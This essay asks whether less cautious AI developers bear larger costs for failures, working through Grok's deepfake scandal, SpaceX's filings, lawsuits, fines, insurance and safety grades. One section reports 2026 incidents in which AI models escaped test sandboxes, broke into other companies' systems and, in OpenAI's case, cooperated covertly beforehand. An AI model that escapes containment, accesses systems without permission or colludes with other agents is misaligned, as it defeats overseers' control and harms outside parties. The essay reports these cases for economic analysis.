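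xAI first limited some of Grok's image functions to paying users. Later in January it said that it had added measures to block requests for sexualized images of real people, and that it stopped users from generating them in places where they were illegal. These changes slowed the abuse without ending it. Reuters found in February that Grok still made sexualized pictures of people even after its reporters had warned that the subjects did not consent. NBC News found in April that it was still publicly making them of actors and pop stars.

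### Alignment failure or product decision

Vergnolle attributes the scandal to a product decision by xAI, which either removed Grok's guardrails or never built them. Her best evidence is internal documents that reportedly show Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year, according to an outside estimate.

A former xAI engineer claims in a lawsuit that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about Grok's safety and bias, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. If he can prove it, xAI knew more about the risks than it admitted. But he is suing for his own benefit, and his warnings may not have been about altered photographs.

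The argument for calling it an alignment failure is that xAI disowned these particular pictures. A firm can choose a design with few restrictions and still not expect what people do with it.

That defense is fairly plausible for the first days of the scandal but much weaker for the spring, by which time xAI knew exactly how people misused the feature and had kept it. The earliest pictures are best described as a foreseeable result of a product decision, and the later ones as a harm that the company was willing to tolerate, or at least had not done enough to stop.

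A plaintiff who shows that xAI made a careless mistake can usually recover her own losses, and she may also win punitive damages if she shows that the company knowingly ignored the danger.

### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX became responsible for Grok when it bought xAI in February 2026. Before selling shares to the public, it had to describe the risks to investors, and it filed the first public version of its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), on May 20. In an amended version from June, *S-1/A*, the company warned that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode present "heightened risks". It listed reputational harm, explicit content, misinformation and "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery", and said these could lead to lawsuits, a backlash from advertisers, or limits on selling the products in some countries.

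SpaceX's warning is much more specific than Microsoft's old warning that AI algorithms may be flawed. But SpaceX wrote it months after the scandal, so it isn't evidence that xAI foresaw what happened. It was also easy to overlook, because the risk factors ran to 38 pages, according to Moneywise's *SpaceX's IPO filing has a whopping 38 pages of risk factors*, and included exploding rockets and colliding satellites.

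SpaceX also acknowledged that investigations in the United States and abroad into Grok's pictures could lead to "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past". Reuters noted that it was unclear whether a regulator might shut out only xAI or the whole of SpaceX. The prospectus gives a precedent from August 2024, when Brazil's Supreme Court froze the Brazilian assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, because of alleged violations by X, which SpaceX did not own at the time. SpaceX could similarly lose some of its satellite business because of a chatbot scandal.

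As of December 2025, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. Only part of this was for complaints about Grok's pictures. The company had $18.6 billion in revenue and a net loss of $4.9 billion in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now*. The reserve was therefore 2.8% of that year's revenue. Even if all of it had been for Grok's pictures, it would have come to about $177 for each of the 3 million pictures.

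By August the reserve had fallen to $354 million, the figure SpaceX's first quarterly report gave for losses that were "probable and reasonably estimable", according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). Swift's *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (2026) attributed the legal costs to disputes over privacy and intellectual property as well as Grok's deepfakes. SpaceX said it would defend itself vigorously, according to Economía Digital's *Musk provisiona 354 millones en SpaceX por litigios con X y Grok* (2026).

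| SpaceX's reserve | Amount | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $530 million | $18.6 billion in revenue for 2025 (2.8%) |
| August 2026 report | $354 million | $7.81 billion in revenue for the second quarter (4.5%) |
| August 2026 report | $354 million | $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September (0.7%) |

The quarter's revenue figure comes from Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026), and the cash figure comes from SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026).

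A reserve falls when the company pays a claim as well as when it lowers an estimate, so the smaller reserve doesn't necessarily mean that SpaceX now expects the Grok cases to cost less. The reserve also doesn't show what SpaceX could lose in the worst case, because the accounting rule covers only losses that the company thinks are likely and can put a number on. An early-stage lawsuit or an investigation without a decision often meets neither condition, so a reserve can include nothing for the largest risk a company faces.

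Investors bought the shares anyway. SpaceX listed on June 12 and raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). A few days later, a shareholder group complained to American regulators about a separate issue. It said the prospectus did not mention that several of xAI's co-founders had left after the merger.

### The cases against xAI

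A group of women in California has brought a proposed class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Firms escape paying partly because few people would spend years in court over a single picture, and a class action addresses that problem. In July a judge let the women stay anonymous, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. Many victims would probably drop their claims if they had to attach their names to the pictures in public.

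In September a judge refused to pause the suit or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Another proposed class action, filed in August, accuses xAI of training Grok on abusive pictures that Grok had made, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*.

xAI may have less legal protection than an ordinary social network. Section 230, an American law from 1996, largely shields websites from liability for what their users post. SpaceX told investors that it relies on this law and on similar European rules to protect activities such as linking, ranking and hosting. Those protections suit a picture that a user made and uploaded. They fit much less well when the company's own model made the picture and posted it, though xAI can argue that the user supplied the photograph and the idea.

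Since August 1, 2026, Minnesota has banned apps and websites that let people generate sexualized images of others without their consent. The state can fine companies $500,000 for each violation, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). At that rate, 1,060 violations would use up the $530 million reserve. xAI asked a federal court to block the law and lost in early September, according to The News International's *Musk's xAI loses court bid to block Minnesota’s strict Deepfake pornography ban* (2026). The law came too late to cover the pictures from January, but it makes a repeat far more expensive.

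| Case | Last known step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission investigation of Grok | No decision by December 3, 2026 | Vergnolle |
| Irish data protection inquiry | Opened in February 2026 | SpaceX |
| French criminal case | Prosecutors asked for preliminary charges in May 2026 | Paris prosecutor's office |
| Investigations in Britain, Canada, Brazil and California | Still open in April 2026 | Reuters |
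| Women's proposed class action | Judge refused to pause or move it in September 2026 | Law360 |
| Proposed class action over training on abusive images | Filed in August 2026 | Law360 |
| xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban | Judge refused to block the law in September 2026 | The News International |
| Al-Khatahtbeh's suit | Filed in November 2026 | Bot Mutiny |

The Irish inquiry concerns personal data, including children's. The US Federal Trade Commission is also studying how xAI and other companies test chatbots that act as companions to young people. The FTC's inquiry covers much of the industry and isn't specifically about Grok's pictures.

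### The European investigation

The Commission opened its investigation in late January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three published annual risk reports assessed Grok. In one report, X called child abuse images a "highly adversarial area" but rated their spread a low risk. X treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of checking users' ages, which doesn't protect a child whose photograph someone else uploads.

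A law that depends on self-assessment will miss a chatbot's failures if the platform can leave the chatbot out of the assessment. Vergnolle argues that X had no right to leave Grok out, because Grok is either part of X or a closely related system. The Commission's decision could settle whether other platforms can leave out the AI they build into their services.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching the DSA's transparency rules, a separate matter from Grok's pictures. Regulators objected, for example, that X's blue checkmarks were deceptive and could expose users to scams, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with those rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

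Enforcement can be slow. In the earlier case, the Commission investigated X for two years before it imposed the fine. X then asked a European court to annul the fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X. If the Grok investigation takes as long, a decision will come around the start of 2028, and an appeal could add years. The Justice Department's support for X may also make the Commission more reluctant to impose a large fine.

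### Maximum fines

European and British regulators can base a fine on a company's worldwide revenue, so the maximum fine rises with revenue. The last column applies each maximum to SpaceX's 2025 revenue.

| Law | Maximum fine | For SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | 6% of yearly revenue | $1.1 billion |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | 4%, or €20 million if that is more | $0.7 billion |
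| EU AI Act, for banned practices | 7%, or €35 million if that is more | $1.3 billion |
| UK Online Safety Act | 10%, or £18 million if that is more | $1.9 billion |

These are upper limits, and X would probably dispute basing them on all of SpaceX's revenue, most of which comes from rockets and satellites. The €120 million fine (about $137 million) was only an eighth of the DSA maximum calculated this way. The EU's ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in December 2026, so the 7% limit is relevant to pictures made after that, not to those from January.

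A large maximum fine does little to change a firm's behavior if the firm doubts that regulators will impose it. In the earlier example of five developers that share the blame for each other's failures, each found caution worthwhile once the direct cost of a failure exceeded $1.1 billion. The maximum DSA fine for SpaceX is also about that much. But if a firm expects only a one-in-four chance of being fined that amount two years after a failure, the expected cost at a 10% discount rate is about $230 million, well below that threshold.

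But delay can also raise the maximum fine for a fast-growing company, because the DSA's limit depends on revenue in the year before the decision. SpaceX's revenue nearly doubled in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Four quarters like that one would bring in about $31 billion and raise the maximum to $1.9 billion.

### Character.AI

Character.AI let people talk to chatbots that played invented or famous characters, and many of its users were teenagers. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December, subject to court approval, a buyer won its platform at auction for a little over $32 million, about 3% of the 2023 valuation.

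In between, parents sued the company over the deaths of their children. The first case to get wide attention was that of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with one of the chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the case continue. She also treated the app as a product, which allowed Garcia to claim that its design was defective.

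Character.AI and Google, which was also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. A settlement compensates the families without the risk of a trial, but it means that no higher court ruled on whether a chatbot is a product. Other developers learned that such suits can survive long enough to be expensive, but they learned little about the amount because the terms were confidential.

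The lawsuits are only one possible cause of the bankruptcy. In August 2024, before Garcia sued, Google hired the two founders and part of their research team and bought a license to the technology. The Wall Street Journal put the price at $2.7 billion. Character.AI then relied more on other companies' models, so it lost much of what made it valuable. It also competed with ChatGPT and other general chatbots that could play characters, and it paid for a lot of computing to serve people who mostly used it for free.

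The company also lost part of its market because of the deaths. In November 2025, under pressure from lawsuits and regulators, it stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. This may have hurt more than the settlements did, since young people were a large part of its audience. Most likely, the company was already weak after the Google deal, and the scandal drove away users and investors it needed to recover. Much of its earlier $1 billion value had moved to Google before the first well-known suit, so the lawsuits can't explain the whole fall in value.

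Google's money also went largely to Character.AI's shareholders, so they made a good return before most of the legal bills arrived. Penalties are a poor deterrent when the people who took the risk can sell their stake before the company is penalized.

Bankruptcy also limits deterrence because a company can't pay more than it has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. If a firm with $32 million in assets takes a risk that might do $500 million of harm, it can lose only $32 million, and its victims bear the rest. Small developers therefore have less to fear from the courts than large ones, unless the victims can also sue a rich partner. For this reason, it was sensible for Garcia to sue Google as well.

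### Suits against OpenAI over deaths

OpenAI is a more attractive defendant because it can pay. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued it in August 2025. They say ChatGPT discouraged their son from seeking help and gave him information about suicide methods. That November, lawyers filed seven more suits in California, four of them over deaths. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman from Connecticut, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself, and the estate says ChatGPT had reinforced his delusion that she was plotting against him.

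By the end of 2025, these added up to at least six wrongful-death suits, none of which had reached a verdict. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death, arguing that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had repeatedly directed him to help, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. Plaintiffs need to show that the chatbot helped cause the death, which is hard when the person was already ill. But they have transcripts, which victims of other defective products rarely have, so a jury can read exactly what the model wrote.

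Several of the suits blame GPT-4o's tendency to agree with people, the same fault that led OpenAI to withdraw an update in April 2025. Withdrawing the update doesn't resolve them. Raine died on April 11, two weeks before its release, so his parents' case concerns the earlier version, which OpenAI chose to restore. OpenAI's greatest legal exposure may therefore come from ordinary private conversations rather than from the widely publicized update.

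Adams was a third party, since the user was her son. Her estate's suit is an example of how courts can make a developer pay for harm to outsiders that no customer would punish. The other people who died were users themselves, but they can no longer switch to a rival, and the failure may stay hidden until a relative finds the conversation.

The suits have already changed the product. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, and began working on a way to estimate users' ages. A developer that fears what a jury might decide can make such changes before a verdict.

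### How insurers treat AI

Insurance could in principle reward caution before anything goes wrong. An AI insurer could charge less to a developer that tests its models well, just as fire insurers charge less for buildings with sprinklers. But the insurer has to know how much safer that developer is, which is difficult when models change every few months and hardly any cases have reached a verdict.

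The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims arising from AI, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Since January 2026, American insurers have also had access to standard wording for excluding generative AI from general business liability policies. A business's ordinary policy may therefore no longer cover what its chatbot does.

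Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once, because they normally rely on their customers' losses being mostly independent. They can survive one very large loss at a single company, but thousands of businesses may use the same model, and one flaw could harm all of those businesses' customers in the same week.

The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and start-ups now sell AI policies that require a company to pass tests first. This cover is small compared with what a leading developer could owe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had both considered using investors' money to settle claims. SpaceX told investors that it relies on its own funds to cover losses from security breaches, including any resulting litigation.

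A rich developer without insurance has a stronger reason to be careful, because it pays for its own failures in full. If a developer has few assets, the lack of insurance mainly means that its victims go unpaid. A law requiring developers to carry liability insurance would help those victims and force insurers to set premiums that reflect each firm's carelessness, though few insurers currently seem able to do this.

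## Whether less cautious developers pay more

An insurer that can't tell careful developers from careless ones can't charge the careless ones more. Anyone who asks whether the market as a whole does so runs into the same difficulty. A fair test would need a measure of each firm's caution from before its failure, because a grade awarded afterwards may only reflect the scandal. It would also need a measure of commercial success, such as sales or market value, and similar failures at different firms, since a bigger loss may otherwise just mean a worse failure. A researcher could then calculate

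extra penalty for carelessness = average loss at less cautious firms − average loss at more cautious firms

Testing whether less cautious developers lose more market value after a failure requires many failures. The noise in Alphabet's shares was about 2.8% over four days. If other developers' shares are as noisy, a researcher would need 16 failures each from more and less cautious developers to detect an extra loss of 2 percentage points, and 63 from each to detect an extra loss of 1 point. There have been only 12 main episodes since Tay, nine of them at companies that had no share price at the time. The available evidence is therefore limited to rough comparisons between firms and a few individual cases.

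### Safety grades and sales

The most convenient measure of caution is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on practices such as testing for dangerous abilities and protecting whistleblowers, using evidence collected up to June 3. Scores run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+), and no company got more than a C+. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in half a year, and the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

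The table shows the scores alongside two measures of success. The first is the percentage of businesses using Ramp, an American expense management company, that pay each developer. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives the October figures for every developer except Google, whose figure is for January and comes from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026). The second measure is market value on the date shown. Google's is a rough estimate for its parent, Alphabet, at the record share price.

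| Developer | Safety score | Businesses paying it | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 44.8% | $1.75 trillion (November 2026) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 40.6% | $852 billion (March 2026) |
| Google | 2.01 (C) | 4.5% | About $5 trillion (May 2026) |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 6.3% | $250 billion (February 2026) |

The two companies with the best scores have by far the most business customers. A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse:

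rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of firms. Google and xAI are each one place out, so the sum is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 60, or 0.8. But with four firms, even identical rankings wouldn't be statistically significant, because chance alone produces a perfect match or a perfect reversal one time in 12.

The correlation also depends on how success is measured. It drops to 0.4 with market value instead of business customers, and further with revenue. Gizmodo reported 2025 revenue of $402 billion for Google and $200 billion for Meta, which scored 1.32 for safety. Fortune reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in November 2026. With Meta added to the list, and assuming xAI's own sales are the smallest, the correlation with revenue is 0.2 if Anthropic sells more than OpenAI and 0.1 if it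 sells less.

Adding a few more firms would not settle the question. With seven firms, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. If the two rankings match perfectly except that the most cautious firm comes fourth in sales and the next three each move up a place, the correlation is 0.79, which is just significant. If that firm comes fifth instead, the correlation is 0.64, which is not significant. With so few firms, a researcher would miss a true correlation of 0.5 more than 80% of the time.

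Ramp's figures are also a crude guide to sales. They count how many businesses pay a developer but not how much they pay, and Ramp's customers are mostly American, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* points out. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that gets Gemini as part of Google's office software may not be counted as paying for it.

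Most importantly, the firms differ in many ways besides caution. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the business AI spending that Kharazian could classify in October, so a developer whose model writes good code will do well whatever its safety grade. Sales may also explain the grades, rather than the other way round, since a company with billions in revenue can afford a big safety team.

The grades aren't independent of failures either. In the July edition, the institute added an indicator for major safety incidents and the company's response to them, so a scandal can lower the grade that is supposed to predict it. The indicator is part of the Current Harms domain. Judging by the published domain grades, removing that domain would keep the top four companies in the same order but bring xAI up to roughly the level of the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

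The experts worked mostly from public documents, and the institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether a company does little or only discloses little. For the first time, xAI did not return the institute's survey. Companies can also earn credit by endorsing a statement against superintelligence that the institute organized, though endorsing it has little to do with how carefully they test a chatbot.

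A tracker described by Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, may avoid some of these problems because it tests how models behave as agents. The models differed widely, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, did worst. Such tests measure the product rather than the care that went into it, though the two should be related. The results came out in December 2026, too late to measure caution before any of the failures discussed here.

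### Grok's scandals and the price of xAI

xAI comes closest to a clear case of a less cautious developer. The institute gave it a D in December 2025, the month before the scandal over Grok's sexualized pictures, and its safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of that year. If investors punish carelessness, they had several chances to do it.

| Date | Event | Value put on xAI | Who set the price |
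|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Merger with X | $113 billion, including X | Musk's own companies |
| January 6, 2026 | Funding round of $20 billion | About $230 billion | Mostly outside investors |
| February 2, 2026 | Merger with SpaceX | $250 billion | Musk's own companies |
| June 12, 2026 | SpaceX share sale | No separate value | Outside investors |

xAI's value roughly doubled between March 2025 and January 2026. In that time Grok had brought up "white genocide" in answers about baseball, praised Hitler and begun undressing women in photographs. In July 2025, days after xAI paused the bot for its antisemitic posts, The Wall Street Journal reported that SpaceX would invest $2 billion in the company.

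These prices are poor evidence that investors didn't care. Musk controlled both sides of the two mergers, and SpaceX, which invested in July, was hardly an outside investor. Outside investors did put in money on January 6, more than xAI had originally sought, but they must have negotiated most of the terms before the pictures became a scandal. They did know about the antisemitic posts, which evidently didn't put them off.

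A comparison with rivals is less flattering to xAI, because all the leading developers became more valuable in this period. Between March 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic's value rose from $61.5 billion to $380 billion, or 6.2 times. OpenAI's rose from $300 billion to $852 billion by March 2026, or 2.8 times. xAI's rose 2.2 times, from $113 billion to the $250 billion that Bloomberg Government gives for the SpaceX merger. (Part of each increase is just the new money that investors put in.)

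One would expect that order if investors rewarded caution, but also if they paid for business customers, which Anthropic was gaining fastest. X also makes up a good part of xAI's value, and an established social network can't be expected to grow like an AI start-up.

After the merger, changes in xAI's value became hard to see from outside. The share sale valued SpaceX at about $1.77 trillion, according to *SpaceX IPO Share Price Slumps Over 50% From Its Peak* (Holloway, 2026). If xAI was still worth $250 billion, it made up 14% of the company, so a scandal that wiped out a tenth of xAI's value would lower SpaceX's by 1.4%. On July 15, SpaceX's shares fell 1.5% for reasons unrelated to Grok's behavior, and closed below their $135 offer price for the first time. *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributed the fall to profit-taking and worries about the company's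 valuation and debt.

By early September, SpaceX shares had lost more than half of their peak value. The fall is weak evidence that the market punished xAI for its safety grade, because SpaceX also builds rockets and runs a satellite network, and it had listed at a very high price for a company that was losing money.

Politics also moves SpaceX's share price. The shares fell 3.8% on November 4, the day after Democrats won both houses of Congress (Prior 2026, *SpaceX (NASDAQ: SPCX) Shares Tumble*), while other big technology stocks rose. *‘The nail that sticks out gets hammered first’* (Osmonbekov 2026) attributed the difference to fears of political retaliation against Musk. At SpaceX's valuation in its share sale, a 3.8% fall would be $67 billion, more than a quarter of xAI's value in the merger.

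Meanwhile, the share of Ramp's customers paying SpaceXAI, the merged AI business that sells Grok, rose from 4.1% in September to 6.3% in October, nine months after the image scandal. Kharazian describes it as the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's data and credits its coding product and a popular agent. In the spring, hardly anyone had used Grok at work. The change suggests that many businesses had stayed away because the product was weak, and came once it improved.

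SpaceX, which owns Grok, also profits from the success of a more careful rival. Anthropic has agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, according to Gizmodo. That is about $15 billion a year, equal to four-fifths of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. So when a business leaves Grok for Claude because it trusts Anthropic more, some of its money may still go to SpaceX.

### Similar break-ins at four developers

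The test incidents of 2026 come closest to the ideal experiment, because four developers with different safety grades had similar failures within a few months. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure test environments and entered other companies' systems. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. The experts who graded the developers had finished collecting evidence in early June, before any of this became public, and their grades ran from Anthropic's C+ to Meta's D+.

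The incidents differed. OpenAI's agents had been communicating and working together before the attack on Hugging Face, and members of Congress demanded urgent action to prevent a repeat. Anthropic's cases began with a set-up mistake. Still, these failures are more alike than a chatbot being rude and a chatbot giving a wrong answer about a telescope.

OpenAI and Anthropic both gained share among Ramp's business customers. In April, 34.4% of these customers paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). By October the shares were 44.8% and 40.6%. Anthropic, the firm with the higher grade, gained slightly more (10.4 points against 8.3), but it had been growing faster long before the incidents.

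Share prices provide little evidence on this question. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded that summer. Meta and Alphabet were, but Alphabet's share price has daily noise of 1.4%, so it would have to fall about 4% in two days before a researcher could rule out chance. Alphabet is worth around $5 trillion, so a fall of that size would be about $200 billion, far more than anyone would expect a test incident to cost.

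Investors were able to price Anthropic in November, after everything that had gone wrong in its tests had become public. On November 18, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week, including safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster. They objected that Anthropic warned against AI that improves itself while racing to build it. The organizers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally.

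Anthropic went public the next day and sold 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised about $81 billion, the most on record, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. The Associated Press reported that the shares closed 17% higher, giving the company a market value of about $1.75 trillion.

If the statement had any effect on the price, it was too small to notice. A first-day gain of this size is ordinary for a company going public in the United States, so it doesn't mean that investors had studied the criticism and dismissed it. The shares fell below $83 within a week, and by December 4 they were about 45% above that price. With swings that large, a researcher couldn't detect a loss of even several percent. Nobody knows what the shares would have sold for if Claude had never entered anyone's systems.

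The statement's complaint doesn't really conflict with Anthropic's top grade. The Future of Life Institute criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for the same retreat from pause commitments, and gave Anthropic only a D+ for its preparations against extreme risks from future AI. A company can be more cautious than its rivals but less cautious than its critics think is safe. Customers can reward a company only for being more cautious than its rivals, because they have to choose among existing companies.

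### When caution costs a contract

A developer can also lose business by being cautious. Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons during a dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 and lost its contract, according to the Future of Life Institute.

The contract was worth at most $200 million, about what Anthropic now pays SpaceX for five days of computing. The Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk threatened much more, because firms that sell to the military might have had to give up Claude too. A federal judge's ruling against the Pentagon in August reduced that danger, but for half a year any contractor choosing a model had a reason to avoid Claude.

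Anthropic may have won more customers than it lost. Its share of chatbot users rose sharply during the dispute, and its growth among businesses also sped up. The share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic rose by 2.8 percentage points in January, before the dispute became public, then by about 11 points over February and March, or about 5.5 a month, and by 3.8 in April. OpenAI, which made its own deal with the Pentagon during the dispute, lost 3.6 points between January and April.

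People may have rewarded Anthropic for taking a stand, but the timing also fits other explanations. Anthropic released new models in February, and Ramp had already called January one of the company's biggest monthly gains. Finance directors also rarely choose programming software based on its maker's position on autonomous weapons. By October, OpenAI had more than regained its lost share without giving up its military work, so any boycott was brief.

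Some of the institute's reviewers would not count Anthropic as especially careful in this area. They criticized its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Iran. Amodei said that he didn't know how the military had used Claude in that strike, but that the use did not break the company's rules because a human had made the final decision. A limit protects people less if the developer can't monitor it, even if it costs the developer just as much in lost contracts.

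In June, Anthropic lost access to customers for another reason. The Commerce Department ordered it to suspend Claude Fable 5 on national security grounds within days of the model's release, and the suspension lasted until July 1. OpenAI later faced similar restrictions. The government was worried about what skilled users could do with these models, not about sloppy testing. American authorities never took Grok offline over its pictures, so in 2026 the federal government interrupted the business of Anthropic, the developer with the highest safety grade, more abruptly than xAI's.

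### Cruise and Waymo

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, faced a decisive penalty after a crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. The department considered the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information, because it had not made clear to officials that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country within days and recalled the software in all 950 vehicles, a step that Allmendinger and colleagues attribute to outside pressure. Its chief executive resigned in November. General Motors stopped funding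 the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

Waymo, which belongs to Alphabet, kept its permits and grew, though it also had failures. In February 2024 it recalled its software after two of its cars hit the same towed pickup truck. Nobody was hurt, and by the autumn of 2024 Waymo was providing more than 150,000 paid rides a week.

Some evidence from before the accident suggested that Cruise was the less cautious of the two. It was expanding into new cities very quickly, and in August 2023 the same department had asked it to halve its San Francisco fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. The two companies fit the prediction that carelessness costs more, but their accidents were too different for a fair comparison.

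Most of the difference came from the permit. Cruise's fines from federal and state authorities came to only about $2.1 million, compared with General Motors' $10 billion. But without a permit Cruise could not sell driverless rides in its main market, and it had to persuade officials that it was safe before it could start again. A chatbot developer needs no permit in most places, so regulators have to prove a case against it while its product stays on sale, as has happened with xAI in Europe.

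The harm was also easy to attribute to one company. An identifiable person was badly injured on a public street, and the car's cameras recorded it. When a chatbot contributes to harm, lawyers can argue for years about what it caused. Cruise then made its situation worse by leaving the most damaging part out of its account of the crash, so officials had to doubt the company's honesty as well as its software.

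Cruise was financially weak in a way that the leading AI developers currently aren't. It was losing billions of dollars a year and depended on General Motors, whose main business was selling ordinary cars. General Motors cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition when it closed the business, and might eventually have closed it even without the accident. Waymo was already operating in the same city, so riders and regulators could keep robotaxis without keeping Cruise. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a small developer that depends on one investor, sells a product much like its rivals' and needs a government's approval every year. None of the companies in the table above fits that description.

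### Careful firms find more of their own failures

Cruise suffered partly for what it failed to report, which gives other firms a reason to be open. For AI developers the incentive often runs the other way, because a firm that looks hard for failures and publishes them will seem worse than one that doesn't. The number that the public sees is

visible failures = actual failures × share that somebody finds × share of those that become public

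Suppose a careful developer has 10 failures a year, finds 80% of them and publishes all it finds, so the public hears about eight. A careless developer has 40, finds 10% and publishes half of those, so the public hears about two. A customer who judges safety by the number of published failures will think the careless developer is four times as safe, although it fails four times as often.

In the incident collection by Allmendinger and colleagues, Anthropic is linked to more incidents than X, where Grok posted its pictures, and OpenAI is linked to more than either. This may be partly because Anthropic and OpenAI have many business customers, which creates more chances for something to go wrong. Some of the incidents may also be public only because the developer reported them. OpenAI, for example, regularly publishes accounts of how people have misused its models, and the Future of Life Institute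 credits it for doing so.

The objection is strongest for the break-ins during tests. Anthropic found its first three only because it searched its own records. A developer that never searched could have had ten times as many and appear to have had none. So xAI's absence from the list of companies with such incidents is no evidence that its models behave better, and a comparison of the four developers that reported them leaves out the firms that look least carefully.

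The objection that firms look worse when they disclose more is much weaker for Grok's scandals, such as its praise of Hitler, because they happened publicly on X. Greater disclosure therefore doesn't explain why xAI looks worse than its rivals. If anything, its public record understates its failures, since it leaves out any that occurred in private conversations or internal tests. The objection is also weaker for Bing Chat and Gemini's pictures, because users discovered those problems themselves.

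The objection changes the estimate of which firms fail more often, but evidence that the market punishes careless firms is still missing. If anything, the objection makes such a penalty less likely, because customers who judge firms by their visible failures will partly punish the wrong ones.

Mandatory disclosure could correct some of this, because honest firms would no longer be the only ones reporting their failures. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. That rule covered only companies that file with American securities regulators, so a similar rule for AI would miss developers that are still private. It would also need to require developers to look for failures, because a break-in during a test is much easier to miss than an injured miner.
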